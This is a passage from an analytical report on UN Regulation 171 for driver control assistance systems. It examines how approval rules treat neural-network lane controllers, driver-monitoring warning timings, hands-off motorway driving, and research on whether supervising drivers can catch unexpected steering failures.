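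Paragraph 3.4.4.1 also requires the documents to set out, for each failure condition covered by the analysis, the warning that the driver or a technician will receive. A manufacturer can't assign a warning to each failure without first listing the failures. If a network plans a path over a lane marking for an unknown reason, the list has no entry for that failure and the documents give no warning for it. On this view, the documentation of a learned controller will always be incomplete, and the authority should refuse approval.

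The definitions in the same annex weaken this argument considerably. A failure is the termination of an intended behaviour "due to a fault manifestation", and a network that misreads roadworks may be running exactly as its makers released it, without any fault. The list of warnings would then need to cover only faults such as blocked cameras, broken wires and corrupted memory, and engineers can complete such a list.

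One possible reply is that paragraph 3.4.4.1 refers back to an analysis of hazards as well as faults, so "failure condition" may have a wider meaning there. Another is that an authority could treat badly trained weights as a software fault, much like a programming error. But a programming error departs from what the programmer meant to write. No one has specified what the weights should be, so the authority could recognise such a fault only by its effects on the road.

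The annex is less strict about dangers that arise without a fault. The analysis only has to show the system's behaviour "in overall terms". The authority confirms that the manufacturer has considered fault-free dangers, which the manufacturer can do by type. Annex 3 mentions FMEA as one possible method. It also mentions fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from unsafe control actions. An STPA could list "steers out of the lane when the lane continues straight ahead" as a single entry that covers every cause, including those nobody has found.

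The procedure for checking the analysis also seems poorly suited to a complete list. The authority checks a selection of hazards, faults and failure conditions. When it simulates a failure, the results have to match the manufacturer's analysis only "to a level of overall effect". The manufacturer doesn't submit the detailed analysis with its application, but must make it available for inspection, for example at its engineering offices, and keep it for ten years after production ends.

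The manufacturer ultimately has to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Paragraph 2.14 defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations within the system boundaries. The comparison is therefore between total risks. Suppose, for illustration, that a system makes a dangerous steering error once every 1,000 hours and the driver corrects 999 out of every 1,000 errors. One uncorrected error then occurs per million hours. An authority could compare the resulting harm with that from manual driving without knowing what caused any of the errors.

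The definition would allow a system to cause some crashes that a human driver would never have had, provided that it prevented at least as much harm elsewhere. Such a standard does not require a complete failure list. A list alone would not be enough to show that a system meets the standard either, because total harm also depends on how often each failure occurs.

The definition is also difficult to apply because it does not specify which drivers or vehicles to use for comparison. The choice of vehicle could decide the result, because paragraph 5.1.5 requires every car with a DCAS to have automatic emergency braking and either a lane departure warning or a system that prevents lane departures. A comparison with the average car on the road, which may have neither, would credit the DCAS for crashes that the emergency brakes prevented. The fairer comparison is with the same car model driven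 manually. The definition also leaves out harm that occurs outside the system boundaries, where a driver might mistakenly rely on the system.

The better reading is that Regulation 171 does not require a complete list of failures, so a learned controller can pass without one. The manufacturer must still list faults and the warnings for them, together with the system's inputs, outputs, units, messages and boundaries. For dangers that arise without a fault, it must carry out a systematic analysis and persuade the authority that it is good enough.

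This arrangement is weak because Annex 3 gives the authority few criteria for judging the analysis. The manufacturer's explanation must be "understandable, logical", and its validation plans must be suitable and complete. Under that wording, a strict authority could refuse a car with a learned controller that a lenient one could approve. Manufacturers have a reason to apply to the lenient authority, since other countries then recognise its approval.

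### What governments and industry have said

Delegates at the UN forum have discussed AI in vehicles since at least December 2020, and their positions broadly match the two readings. In May 2023, the carmakers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA set out the industry's view in *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023). The OICA expert who presented it to GRVA said that existing UN vehicle regulations were still effective for machine learning "as currently used in vehicles".

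That position is consistent with the reading above, but it is weak evidence about learned controllers approved today. The statement came ten months before WP.29 adopted Regulation 171 and covered only the uses of machine learning current at the time.

Several regulators were less comfortable. According to the minutes published with CLEPA and OICA's *Initial points and terms to support discussions around the use of AI* (2023), the British expert said that systems developed with machine learning are difficult to test and assess. The European Commission's expert also found the technology difficult to evaluate and saw potential in monitoring it after sale. The French expert liked the industry's principle of validating software and then freezing it, but raised the problem of non-repeatability. Canada's expert still preferred technology-neutral requirements.

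The motoring federation FIA had raised a different concern that January, in a paper listed as the FIA Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence and vehicle regulations* (2023). FIA's expert spoke of the transparency needed at the type approval of systems that contain AI. A year earlier, FIA had called for transparency about the technology for consumers' sake, according to the minutes in UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence*. Regulation 171 partly provides this transparency by giving the authority access to the manufacturer's analysis. Buyers get an explanation of the system's capabilities, limitations and boundaries, but not the analysis.

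Industry and FIA then worked together on a draft resolution. The CLEPA, OICA and FIA Foundation's *Proposal amendment to the draft resolution with guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) revised it in September. Germany's expert had already wondered whether its recommendations would be too weak, and the United Kingdom had suggested provisions on training data. In November 2023, according to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the British representative wanted the draft to describe how authorities should assess AI. Two months later GRVA lowered the draft's status by changing "resolution" in its title to "guidance document". Canada and the Commission then felt that WP.29 did not need to endorse it.

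WP.29 adopted the text in June 2024 as UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). It contains definitions, examples of use and general recommendations, including that AI systems should be validated and assessed before deployment. That recommendation is largely uncontroversial, but an assessor would still need to know how to validate and assess a neural network before approving it.

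The United Kingdom and Germany acknowledged this in March 2025, when they proposed a working group on AI. They wrote in UNECE's *AI* (2025) that manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, and that authorities and technical services "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes". Their assessment is more telling than the industry's because their own authorities have to do the auditing. Canada, China, the EU, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States supported the proposal. The EU added that the group's work should not prevent countries from drafting binding requirements later.

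WP.29 adopted the group's terms of reference in June 2025, according to UNECE's *Artificial intelligence in vehicles* (2025). The group had planned to finish within a year, but progress has been slow. In March 2026 it obtained revised terms, set out in UNECE's *AI informal group* (2026), under which it would produce a reference document with guiding questions and answers. The Commission's representative doubted whether this would still meet the needs of some countries. Sweden's representative supported the change but said that someone would eventually have to clarify how authorities and technical services should assess the use of AI.

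According to UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026), the group had compiled literature, use cases and definitions by June but had not finished the reference document. The group's definitions first included "neural network" in UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated May. WP.29 gave the group another year.

A later version of the draft, dated August 2026 and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, instead sorts AI-related risks by stage, from specification through data management, training and verification to operation. It also describes ways to manage them, drawn from standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. This would suit a learned controller better than a list of component failures does. However, the formal document is not due until June 2027, and as a reference document it would not bind an authority.

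### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI, and a learned lane keeper is almost certainly high-risk. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under the EU's vehicle approval laws. An amendment of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed what counts as a safety component by excluding AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, automation or convenience. But AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety still counts, so a manufacturer could not avoid these requirements by calling its lane keeper a comfort feature.

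For cars, the classification has few direct consequences. The Act sorts EU product laws into two lists, Sections A and B. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, its high-risk requirements apply alongside the product law. Vehicle type approval is in Section B. Under the amended Article 2(2), only the classification rule, a new article on testing in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, which include changes to the sector laws themselves, apply to Section B products. Three more articles, on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments), apply only once the sector's own law has taken up the high-risk requirements. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, had already concluded from the earlier wording that the Act would not apply directly and sector law would remain the main source of rules for AI in cars.

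The Act can still influence vehicle rules indirectly. The European Commission's *Article 107* page shows that the Act amends the EU's type-approval law. Under the amendment, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, on AI safety components in vehicles. The *Article 109* page shows the same duty for implementing acts under the EU regulation on general vehicle safety. Taking requirements into account is a weaker duty than imposing them. Neither article governs how UN regulations are drafted in Geneva, where the EU negotiates with countries that have no AI Act.

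Under the 2026 amendment, the sector laws for vehicles and other Section B products are expected to incorporate equivalent requirements "in due course", with no date given. The amendment does set a date for machinery, which it moved from Section A to Section B. The Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery law, with effect by 2 August 2028.

Those requirements would fill one of the gaps in Annex 3. Article 10 of the Act sets quality criteria for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, and the amendment lists unpredictable model behaviour and poor robustness among the risks the Act is meant to address. Until vehicle law includes similar requirements, an assessor who wants to know how a manufacturer chose its training data has to rely on the awkward phrase in paragraph 3.4.2 about the realisation of the system logic.

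## How must the car check that the driver is supervising?

When a manufacturer cannot list the situations in which a learned controller will fail, the driver has to deal with most of them. Regulation 171 requires the car to check that the driver can do so. UNECE's introduction to the regulation describes overreliance as a safety risk because "the better the system, the more likely the driver is to trust" it, and the less closely the driver supervises over time. A driver may therefore need closer monitoring with a controller that makes a serious mistake once in several months than with one that drifts every few minutes.

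The monitoring rules, in paragraph 5.5.4.2, define inattention and set the longest time the car may wait before each warning. Later versions shortened some of those times, and also let drivers take their hands off the wheel and let the car start manoeuvres by itself.

### What the car measures

The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. A driver who has let go of the steering wheel is "motorically disengaged", and a driver who isn't looking at anything relevant to driving is "visually disengaged". The regulation leaves the choice of sensors to the manufacturer. Carmakers usually detect hands with a sensor that measures force on the steering or touch on the rim, and monitor eyes with an infrared camera pointed at the driver's face.

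The system must at least be able to detect where the driver is looking. It may use the position of the driver's head instead if it can't determine that, or if inattention can be detected sooner that way.

The manufacturer decides, within limits, what counts as looking away by specifying which areas are relevant to driving and when, and it explains this to the approval authority. The windscreen would always be relevant, and a side mirror might be relevant only before a lane change. The original version excludes the dashboard and instrument panel, so a driver who stares at the speedometer is visually disengaged. A May 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, has a three-second limit for the dashboard, so a short look at the instruments would apparently count as attention.

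The system may become active only if it can monitor the driver, who must be in the seat with the belt fastened. If it temporarily can't judge the driver's gaze, it must not take the car out of its lane. This wording seems to allow lane keeping to continue while the camera can't see the driver's eyes, and the paragraph sets no limit on how long "temporarily" may last.

### The warning sequence

Above 10 km/h, the car must respond to inattention in steps. The table gives the latest time the original version allows for each step, counted from when the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel. The distances assume a constant 130 km/h, about 36 metres a second.

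| Step | Eyes away | Hands off the wheel | Hands off, eyes confirmed on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s (180 m) | 5 s (180 m) | 10 s (360 m) |
| Stronger request | 8 s (290 m) | 15 s (540 m) | 20 s (720 m) |
| Order to take control | 13 s (470 m) | None required | None required |
| Automatic stop begins | 18 s (650 m) | 25 s (900 m) | 30 s (1,080 m) |

The first request to hold the wheel can be just a symbol on the display. A request to look at the road must add a sound, a vibration or some other signal, unless the system can confirm that the driver has seen the display. The order to take control, which the regulation calls a direct control alert, tells the driver to start steering immediately without assistance. If the driver has both let go of the wheel and looked away, the car uses the warning sequence for looking away, which is faster.

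These are outer limits, so a manufacturer can warn sooner, skip steps or give several warnings together. It can also monitor the driver more strictly than the regulation requires, as Tesla reportedly does in the Netherlands.

The last row gives the time when the automatic stop begins. From 130 km/h, a car braking at 3 m/s², for example, would need another 12 seconds and about 220 metres to come to rest. It could therefore travel almost 900 metres after the driver fell unconscious. In the original version, a car that can propose lane changes must also be able to move to a slower lane or the emergency lane during such a stop on a motorway, if that is safe.

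Short glances back at the road can keep the sequence from starting. A driver counts as attentive again after looking at a relevant area for long enough, which may be as little as 0.2 seconds. Someone who repeatedly looked at a phone for 4.8 seconds and then glanced up for 0.2 seconds would have their eyes off the road 96 percent of the time without reaching the five-second limit. The original version requires the manufacturer to have a strategy for repeated short glances away but lets it decide the details. How well the car handles this ordinary way of using a phone therefore depends on what the authority accepts.

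The original version also does little to stop drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings. The manufacturer must, at a minimum, block further use of the system after more than one automatic stop, until the driver next restarts the car.

### Hands-off driving on motorways

The 01 series allows a system to omit hands-on requests on a motorway at up to 130 km/h. The regulation's term is "highway", meaning a road closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical separation between the two directions of traffic. No country applying the regulation objected to the series during the six-month waiting period, according to the United Nations (2025) notice that made it binding.

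As UNECE's Spanish text shows, drivers with their hands off get less time to look away at higher speeds. The limit for the first eyes-on request is 5 seconds up to 60 km/h and 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h, with a straight line in between:

t = 5 − 1.5 × (v − 60) / 70

Here v is the speed in km/h and t is the time in seconds. At 100 km/h the limit is about 4.1 seconds. At 130 km/h the car covers about 125 metres before the first request, compared with 180 metres under the original rule, so the wait is 30 percent shorter. The intervals between the later steps are unchanged, however, so the whole sequence is only 8 percent shorter. The automatic stop may begin as late as 16.5 seconds after the driver looks away, when the car has travelled about 600 metres.

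If the car detects that it is approaching a condition that requires hands on the wheel, it must ask the driver to take hold of the wheel at least five seconds before reaching that condition. If it detects the condition later than that, it must order the driver to take control, unless it will keep helping with the steering once the driver's hands are back on the wheel. The manufacturer must show the authority that drivers can control the car when detection is this late.

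If the system never detects the condition, it gives neither warning. The driver is then protected only by the general requirement that the car's actions remain controllable, and first has to reach for the wheel.

Several other changes in the 01 series apply whether or not the driver's hands are on the wheel:

- If a driver looks back at the road after an eyes-on request and then looks away again for at least one second within the next two, the car must repeat the request immediately.
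- Manufacturers must design the system to prevent misuse such as tapping the wheel to silence a hands-on request.
- The system becomes unavailable for at least 30 minutes after one automatic stop, two orders to take control or three stronger requests within half an hour.

The lock-out improves considerably on the original rule because it applies to drivers who always respond just before the car would stop. The rule on repeated requests does less about the phone user described above, since it takes effect only after the car has issued a request. The manufacturer's own strategy would still have to detect a driver who always looks up before the car issues a request, and the manufacturer must now document that strategy and explain it to the authority.

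### Manoeuvres that the car starts

A system-initiated manoeuvre is one the car decides on without the driver choosing it at that moment, such as pulling out to overtake. The original version left the requirements for these manoeuvres blank, and according to GlobalAutoRegs, a supplement later removed references to them to prevent misinterpretation.

The 01 series requires the car to announce the manoeuvre early enough for the driver to reject it. The car must not begin the manoeuvre within seven seconds of an eyes-on request, and must first have detected the driver looking in the appropriate direction. Drivers also have to confirm, usually once a month, that they have read and understood the information about the system. A tap on a screen is weak evidence that they understand it, and UNECE concedes in its introduction that no regulation can guarantee this.

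Under the 01 series, the car may start manoeuvres only on motorways and only while it is checking that the driver's hands are on the wheel. A driver can therefore use hands-off driving or automatic overtaking, but not both at once. ETSC's *UN working party cautious on driving features that blur the lines* (2025) reported this compromise when the drafters reached it, and said that carmakers had pressed them hard to allow hands-off operation.

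The 02 series soon ended this compromise. It lets drivers have both at once on motorways and extends manoeuvres started by the car to other roads, provided the driver's hands are on the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs lists "enhanced driver disengagement monitoring and warning strategies" among the contents of the 02 series. It also reports that a late amendment added a reference to the two seconds before the car drives off, apparently so that the car does not pull away while the driver is looking elsewhere.

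Requiring hands on the wheel in towns makes sense for steering errors, because the driver can correct them without first reaching for the wheel, but it helps less with braking. ETSC's *Briefing* on the negotiations lists roundabouts, junctions and pedestrian crossings as places where drivers have little chance to override the car unless they already have a foot on the brake and react very quickly. Paragraph 5.5.4.2 requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes, but not their feet.

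### Roads that resemble motorways

Many fast roads have two lanes in each direction and a central barrier but do not count as highways under the regulation because they are open to cyclists. A May 2026 proposal would let 01-series systems omit hands-on requests on these "highway-like" roads too, with the same 130 km/h limit.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the road must have at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h and a physical separation between directions of traffic, with no level crossings, junctions or marked pedestrian crossings on the same level as the traffic. The system must verify these features for at least 500 metres or 30 seconds. It must ask the driver to put their hands on the wheel at least seven seconds before the road ends, which is about 250 metres at 130 km/h. The manufacturer must also demonstrate that the system operates safely around cyclists.

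An earlier draft from the carmakers' association OICA, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, stated explicitly that pedestrians and cyclists are not prohibited on such roads, and added a track test with a moving bicycle. Cyclists on these roads usually ride near the edge of the lane, where an unexpected movement of less than a metre could be fatal, and seven seconds' notice of the end of the road would not help with that kind of error.

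GRVA discussed the idea in May 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' record of the session, China's expert considered it incompatible with China's road classification, and France's expert understood it to be meant only for the 02 series. Norway's expert asked what safety benefit it might bring, but the minutes record no answer. GRVA still sent the proposal forward for a vote in November.

### The objections of Norway and China

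Norway's question in May followed from a concern it had raised in January that the 02 series might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving, although its representative welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring. China had asked at the same session for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The answer had practical consequences for China because it was following the regulation closely while writing its own national standard.

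Norway's concern is reasonable. On a motorway under the 02 series, the car can steer, control its speed and start overtaking on its own while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The driver only has to watch and step in if something goes wrong. The main difference a driver would notice from a level 3 system is that the car gives a warning when they look away, although the driver is still legally responsible.

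The chair of the task force drafting the amendments says that new versions add uses and do not repair safety defects. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that frequent amendments show the earlier versions to be unsafe, but it also means that each new version builds on the assumption that the previous one works. For example, the hands-off sequence keeps the original intervals between the first eyes-on request and the automatic stop. If those intervals are too long, the newer versions have the same problem.

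A year earlier, in January 2025, other governments (the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom) had asked for evidence from systems already deployed or in development, according to a list of documents for the regulation, cited here as UNECE. In May 2026, with the 02 series already drafted, the task force was seeking feedback on how the existing provisions had worked in practice. It then planned to pause until it received written proposals. It would have been more sensible to collect the feedback before drafting, although few cars had been approved under the regulation by then, so there may not have been much to collect.

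### What the sensors can miss

All these timings depend on the car correctly detecting where the driver is looking. Paragraph 5.5.4.2 sets no minimum accuracy for this. The manufacturer documents the monitoring system and demonstrates it to the authority, which has to decide whether the system is good enough.

Even a small error rate could matter because of the 200-millisecond rule. Suppose that a driver looks away for five seconds while the system judges the driver's gaze every 200 milliseconds, or 25 times. If each judgement has a 2 percent chance of wrongly placing the driver's eyes on the road, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is:

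1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40

If a system accepted 200 milliseconds as renewed attention, each such error would restart the five-second count, and the first request would come late in about 40 percent of cases. This is not an estimate for any actual car, because real errors tend to occur in clusters and manufacturers can require a longer look at the road. But a monitor described as "98 percent accurate" could still miss many long glances. An authority would do better to ask how often the system gives each warning on time, broken down by lighting, eyewear and glance direction.

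Gaze direction matters because people can move their eyes without moving their heads. A driver whose face points at the windscreen may be reading a phone held just below it. A camera with a clear view of the pupils can often detect this, but dark glasses, reflections or strong sunlight can hide the pupils. If the system then relies on head position, such a driver will seem to be watching the road.

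Some drivers trick the sensors. A sensor that measures force on the steering can't distinguish a hand from a weight hung on the wheel, so a camera is a useful second check. The regulation requires manufacturers to take effective measures against reasonably foreseeable misuse and tampering with the system. A covered camera should be fairly easy to detect, since the car then has no face to track. Drivers who have learned from experience how long they can look away before the car reacts are harder to detect.

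No camera can measure whether the driver is thinking about the road. UNECE acknowledges in the introduction that monitoring looks for physical signs and is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". For hands-off driving, the 01 series partly addresses this by requiring the car to issue an eyes-on request if the driver's gaze or head has not moved for a significant time, which the manufacturer defines. This may catch someone who is staring ahead lost in thought, because attentive drivers keep checking mirrors and other traffic. The May 2026 proposals would also add an assessment of changes in gaze to the general monitoring rules.

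None of these rules depends on whether a simple formula or a neural network steers the car. The time a driver may look away also does not depend on how often the system fails or whether it can detect its own failures. In the earlier example, the car reached the lane marking about a second after it began to steer wrongly. Even at 130 km/h with hands off the wheel, the driver could look at a phone for that entire second without the rules requiring a warning.

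## Can a supervising driver catch a failure that nobody predicted?

Most of Regulation 171 depends on the argument that a driver who watches the road will see the car heading for a lane marking and turn the wheel back. The monitoring rules support this argument. The correction is the same whether a broken wire, a patch of shadow or a badly trained network caused the movement, so nobody needs to have predicted the cause. If this argument is right, gaps in a manufacturer's list of possible failures matter much less.

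A supervising driver can catch a failure that nobody predicted, because the driver doesn't need to know its cause. But this works only if the driver notices the error and acts before it does any harm, and if drivers still do this after months of watching the car steer correctly.

### About one second to the marking

Paragraph 5.3.6.1 requires the system's actions to remain controllable for the driver. UNECE defines controllability as "a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided" once a hazardous condition occurs. The regulation sets no minimum probability, so the authority has to decide what probability is high enough.

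Some simple geometry shows how demanding the requirement is. Take a car 1.9 metres wide, slightly wider than the one in the earlier example, in the centre of a straight lane 3.5 metres wide. It has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. The controller wrongly starts steering to one side as hard as the regulation allows, so sideways acceleration rises at 5 m/s³ until it reaches 3 m/s². That takes 0.6 seconds, by which time the car has moved 18 centimetres and is travelling sideways at 0.9 m/s. The time *t* for the remaining 62 centimetres follows from:

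0.62 = 0.9t + ½ × 3 × t²

This gives 0.41 seconds, so the car reaches the marking about 1.0 second after the error began. If software capped the sideways acceleration at 0.5 m/s², the same error would take about 1.8 seconds to carry the car that far.

The driver has to act sooner than that, because the car keeps moving sideways until the driver's correction has stopped it. Suppose the correction immediately produces a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² in the opposite direction. To keep the car inside the marking, the driver must begin steering back within 0.8 seconds of the error at the regulation's limits, or within 1.7 seconds under the lower cap.

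People can't reliably react in 0.8 seconds. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier research and concludes that drivers who are already steering take 0.6 to 1.2 seconds to start a steering correction in an urgent and surprising situation. Supervising drivers are slower. The paper cites an experiment by Shen and others in which a sudden crosswind pushed the car towards the oncoming lane on a straight road. Drivers who were already steering reacted after 0.69 seconds on average, and drivers supervising a level 2 system after 1.27 seconds.

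| Event | Time after the error or gust begins |
|---|---|
| Driver must counter-steer, error at the regulation's limits | 0.8 s |
| Car reaches the marking, error at the regulation's limits | 1.0 s |
| Average reaction of supervising drivers to a gust | 1.27 s |
| Driver must counter-steer, error capped at 0.5 m/s² | 1.7 s |
| Car reaches the marking, error capped at 0.5 m/s² | 1.8 s |

The supervising drivers' reaction times in the gust experiment had a standard deviation of 0.61 seconds. If the times were normally distributed, more than three quarters of drivers would miss the 0.8-second deadline and about a quarter would miss the 1.7-second one. This estimate is rough because reaction times usually have a long tail of slow responses, but it suggests that a lower cap would help a great deal, though many drivers would still react too late. A driver who has just looked down at a phone would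 probably miss both deadlines, which pass well before the five-second limit on looking away.

### Limiting the steering

Of the controllability strategies mentioned earlier, limiting the steering output suits a learned controller particularly well. A short piece of conventional software between the network and the steering motor caps the steering commands. Engineers can analyse that software with ordinary methods and test it by feeding in absurd paths. The cap works equally well against errors that nobody has imagined, so it provides some of the protection that a complete list of failures would.

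The drawback is that a car needs sideways acceleration to go round bends. With a cap of 0.5 m/s², it could follow only curves with a radius above about 1,540 metres at 100 km/h, or 2,610 metres at 130 km/h. Engineers could instead apply the cap to the difference between the network's command and the steering the road requires. The limiter would then need independent information about the road, from a map or a separate lane detector, and at roadworks both might be wrong.

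Adjusting the car's position in the lane gives the driver little extra time to correct an error. If the error is at full strength, moving the car 20 centimetres away from oncoming traffic adds less than a tenth of a second.

A steering limit can itself cause a lane departure. Paula and colleagues drove cars with Volkswagen's Travel Assist and Tesla's Autopilot on a winding country road and found that they could run wide in tight bends, because the systems may not exceed a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s². In a bend with a radius of 190 metres, a car reaches that limit at about 86 km/h. The system should slow down beforehand, but if the network misjudged the curve, the car could still enter it too fast. The driver would then have to steer more sharply than the system is allowed to.

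The researchers recreated this situation in a simulator with 32 drivers aged 24 to 46, none of them distracted. The system drove faultlessly for almost nine kilometres. It then ran wide in a bend and entered the oncoming lane, with another car less than three seconds away, and gave no warning until 0.35 seconds after crossing the centre line. One participant, who had little confidence in such systems, had been overriding it throughout and took the bend manually. The other 31 all left the lane. Their steering reactions took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds, measured from the moment the front tyre began to cross the line.

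These times are hard to compare with those in the table because they are measured from when the car reached the line, and a driver could have seen it drifting earlier. But nobody intervened earlier. All 31 drivers said afterwards that they felt the need to act when the car was close to the centre line or about to cross it. Waiting seems natural when the system has been steering well, because small drifts usually correct themselves and a driver who grabbed the wheel at every one would hardly be using the system. But it also uses up much of the available time before the driver starts to react.

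### Gentle failures and slow reactions

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, measured this more systematically. A silent failure is one that comes without warning. In their simulator, the car followed a bend with a radius of 80 metres until the researchers added a constant error to its rate of turn. They varied the error so that, if the driver did nothing, the car would leave the road sooner in some trials and later in others. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

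Call the time that the car would have taken to leave the road F. The time still remaining when the average driver took over, T, was roughly:

T = 0.33 + 0.36F

When a failure would have put the car off the road in 4.7 seconds, the driver took over after about 2.7 seconds, with about 2.0 seconds left. Each extra second of available time added only 0.36 seconds to that margin, because drivers reacted 0.64 seconds later. If the same relationship held for the much faster errors in the lane example, lowering the cap to 0.5 m/s² would delay the car's arrival at the marking by 0.8 seconds but add only about 0.3 seconds to the driver's margin.

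The drivers in this experiment kept the car on the road in more than 99 percent of trials. They had good reason to be alert, because each trial lasted only 15 seconds and contained an error, although some errors were negligible. They had also been told to keep the car within the road edges. The simulator treated the car as a point with no width, which made the road seem wider. When Mole and colleagues used these results to model plausible failures on real roads, they predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes.

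In some trials the drivers also had to listen for certain letters in a spoken list and press a button when they heard one. In those trials they took over with about 0.1 seconds less time left and, at the same level of urgency, turned the wheel about 12 percent less. These effects are small, but a camera that tracks gaze would not detect their cause, because the task didn't require drivers to look at anything.

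Differences between drivers accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in the model's predictions, and differences in the same driver from one occasion to the next for about 61 percent. A manufacturer therefore can't solve the problem just by excluding poor drivers, since a driver who usually reacts promptly may sometimes be slow.

Late warnings don't help much either. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests with two real cars in which the request to take over came, on average, only about half a second before the car left its lane. The paper gives drivers' average reaction time to such a request as 2.72 seconds.

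### Looking at an obstacle and still hitting it

A swerve leaves the driver little time to react, but the driver can feel the car move sideways. When the system fails to respond to something ahead, the driver may have much more time, but the car's behaviour doesn't change, so a driver who sees the obstacle still has to work out that the car won't respond to it.

Victor and colleagues tested this on a track in 2018. Volunteers supervised a car that followed another vehicle very reliably for half an hour. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane to reveal either a stationary car or a bag of rubbish, and the system did not react. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it. fka's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), a study of hands-off driving for the German carmakers' association VDA, cites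 this result and notes that explicit instructions about the system's limits had not prevented the crashes.

Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had expected the car to act. Some may also have assumed that the organisers of a track experiment would not let them crash, so the 28 percent is not an estimate for public roads. The result still undermines the idea that a driver who is watching the road is ready to intervene, and all of these drivers would have counted as attentive under Regulation 171.

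Something similar may happen with steering. In manual driving, the eyes continually guide the hands, and automatic steering breaks that link. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites an experiment by Navarro and others on avoiding obstacles, in which drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead than manual drivers. But after taking over, they strayed further sideways and came closer in time to a collision, which suggests they were less ready to steer.

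Failures to respond are a particular concern with learned controllers. A system may detect an obstacle and still not brake for it, as TransFuser++ did in the simulator. A display showing what the system had detected could then reassure the driver just when they need to intervene.

### The industry's study of hands-off driving

fka's study is the most substantial evidence in favour of relying on the driver. It ran from August 2021 to November 2022 and included a field test around Munich, four simulator experiments and a survey of American users. Its main comparison was between conventional level 2 systems, which check for hands on the wheel, and hands-off systems, which use a camera to check the driver's eyes. fka found no systematic disadvantage for hands-off driving in how quickly or successfully drivers intervened.

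Three types of event in the simulators tested this directly:

| Event | Crashes with hands-on system | Crashes with hands-off system |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks or end of lane | 5 of 116 | 2 of 133 |
| Vehicle ahead moves away to reveal an obstacle | 1 of 60 | 5 of 97 |
| System lets the car drift out of its lane | 0 of 77 | 1 of 74 |

The hands-off drivers did better at roadworks, where they could see the problem coming, and worse when an obstacle appeared suddenly. The numbers are too small to establish either difference, but fka plausibly suggests that drivers who see a problem coming put their hands on the wheel in advance, which they can't do in a sudden event. Earlier studies had found that moving the hands to the wheel takes about 0.3 seconds.

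The lane-drift results are the most relevant to a learned controller, but they are weaker support for it than they seem. fka counted only contact with the roadside barrier as a failure, so a driver who crossed the lane marking and then recovered counted as a success. fka also rated the results under ISO 26262, which calls a hazard "simply controllable" if at least 99 percent of drivers can avoid harm and "normally controllable" if at least 90 percent can. On that scale, the hands-off drift was normally controllable. One contact in 74 is reassuring, but it is also compatible with a true rate of 6 percent.

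ETSC (2024) criticised the study in a letter to the European Commission because a safety co-driver sat in the car during the road tests, which would discourage anyone from picking up a phone, and because several conclusions contradicted other research. ETSC's most important objection was that the study never compared hands-off systems with hands-on systems that also monitor the driver's eyes. fka acknowledges that its experiments changed the monitoring and the permitted hand position at the same time. The results may therefore show that monitoring a driver's eyes is useful but reveal little about whether letting go of the wheel is safe.

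Norway also objected. The industry presented the study to the UN task force in January 2023, and UNECE lists written comments on it from Norway in May and October. Three days after the October comments, Norway submitted a paper titled "How much automation is safe to implement in L2 systems?" That question covers more than hand position, and Norway raised related objections in 2026.

ETSC's letter draws partly on *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use* (Carsten, Perrier and Jamson, 2023), a review for the British transport department. According to ETSC, the literature in that review strongly suggests that hands-on systems already encourage drivers to turn to other activities and that hands-off systems make this worse. Oliver Carsten also co-signed the letter, so the letter and the review are not independent opinions.

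The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has since studied the question. UNECE lists a May 2025 JRC study of how effective driver monitoring is, and July results on controllability and drivers' reactions. The task force therefore had research on both subjects several months before its first working draft of the 02 series in November. In December the JRC proposed that manufacturers report cases in which the car starts a manoeuvre while the driver is disengaged. Such reports would be useful for counting lapses of attention even when no crash followed.

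### What drivers do after months of use

Experiments last about an hour, and fka accepts that its study could not assess long-term effects. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has followed drivers for longer. Paula and colleagues cite its finding that as drivers became familiar with the system, they took their hands off the wheel more often, for up to the 15 seconds it allowed.

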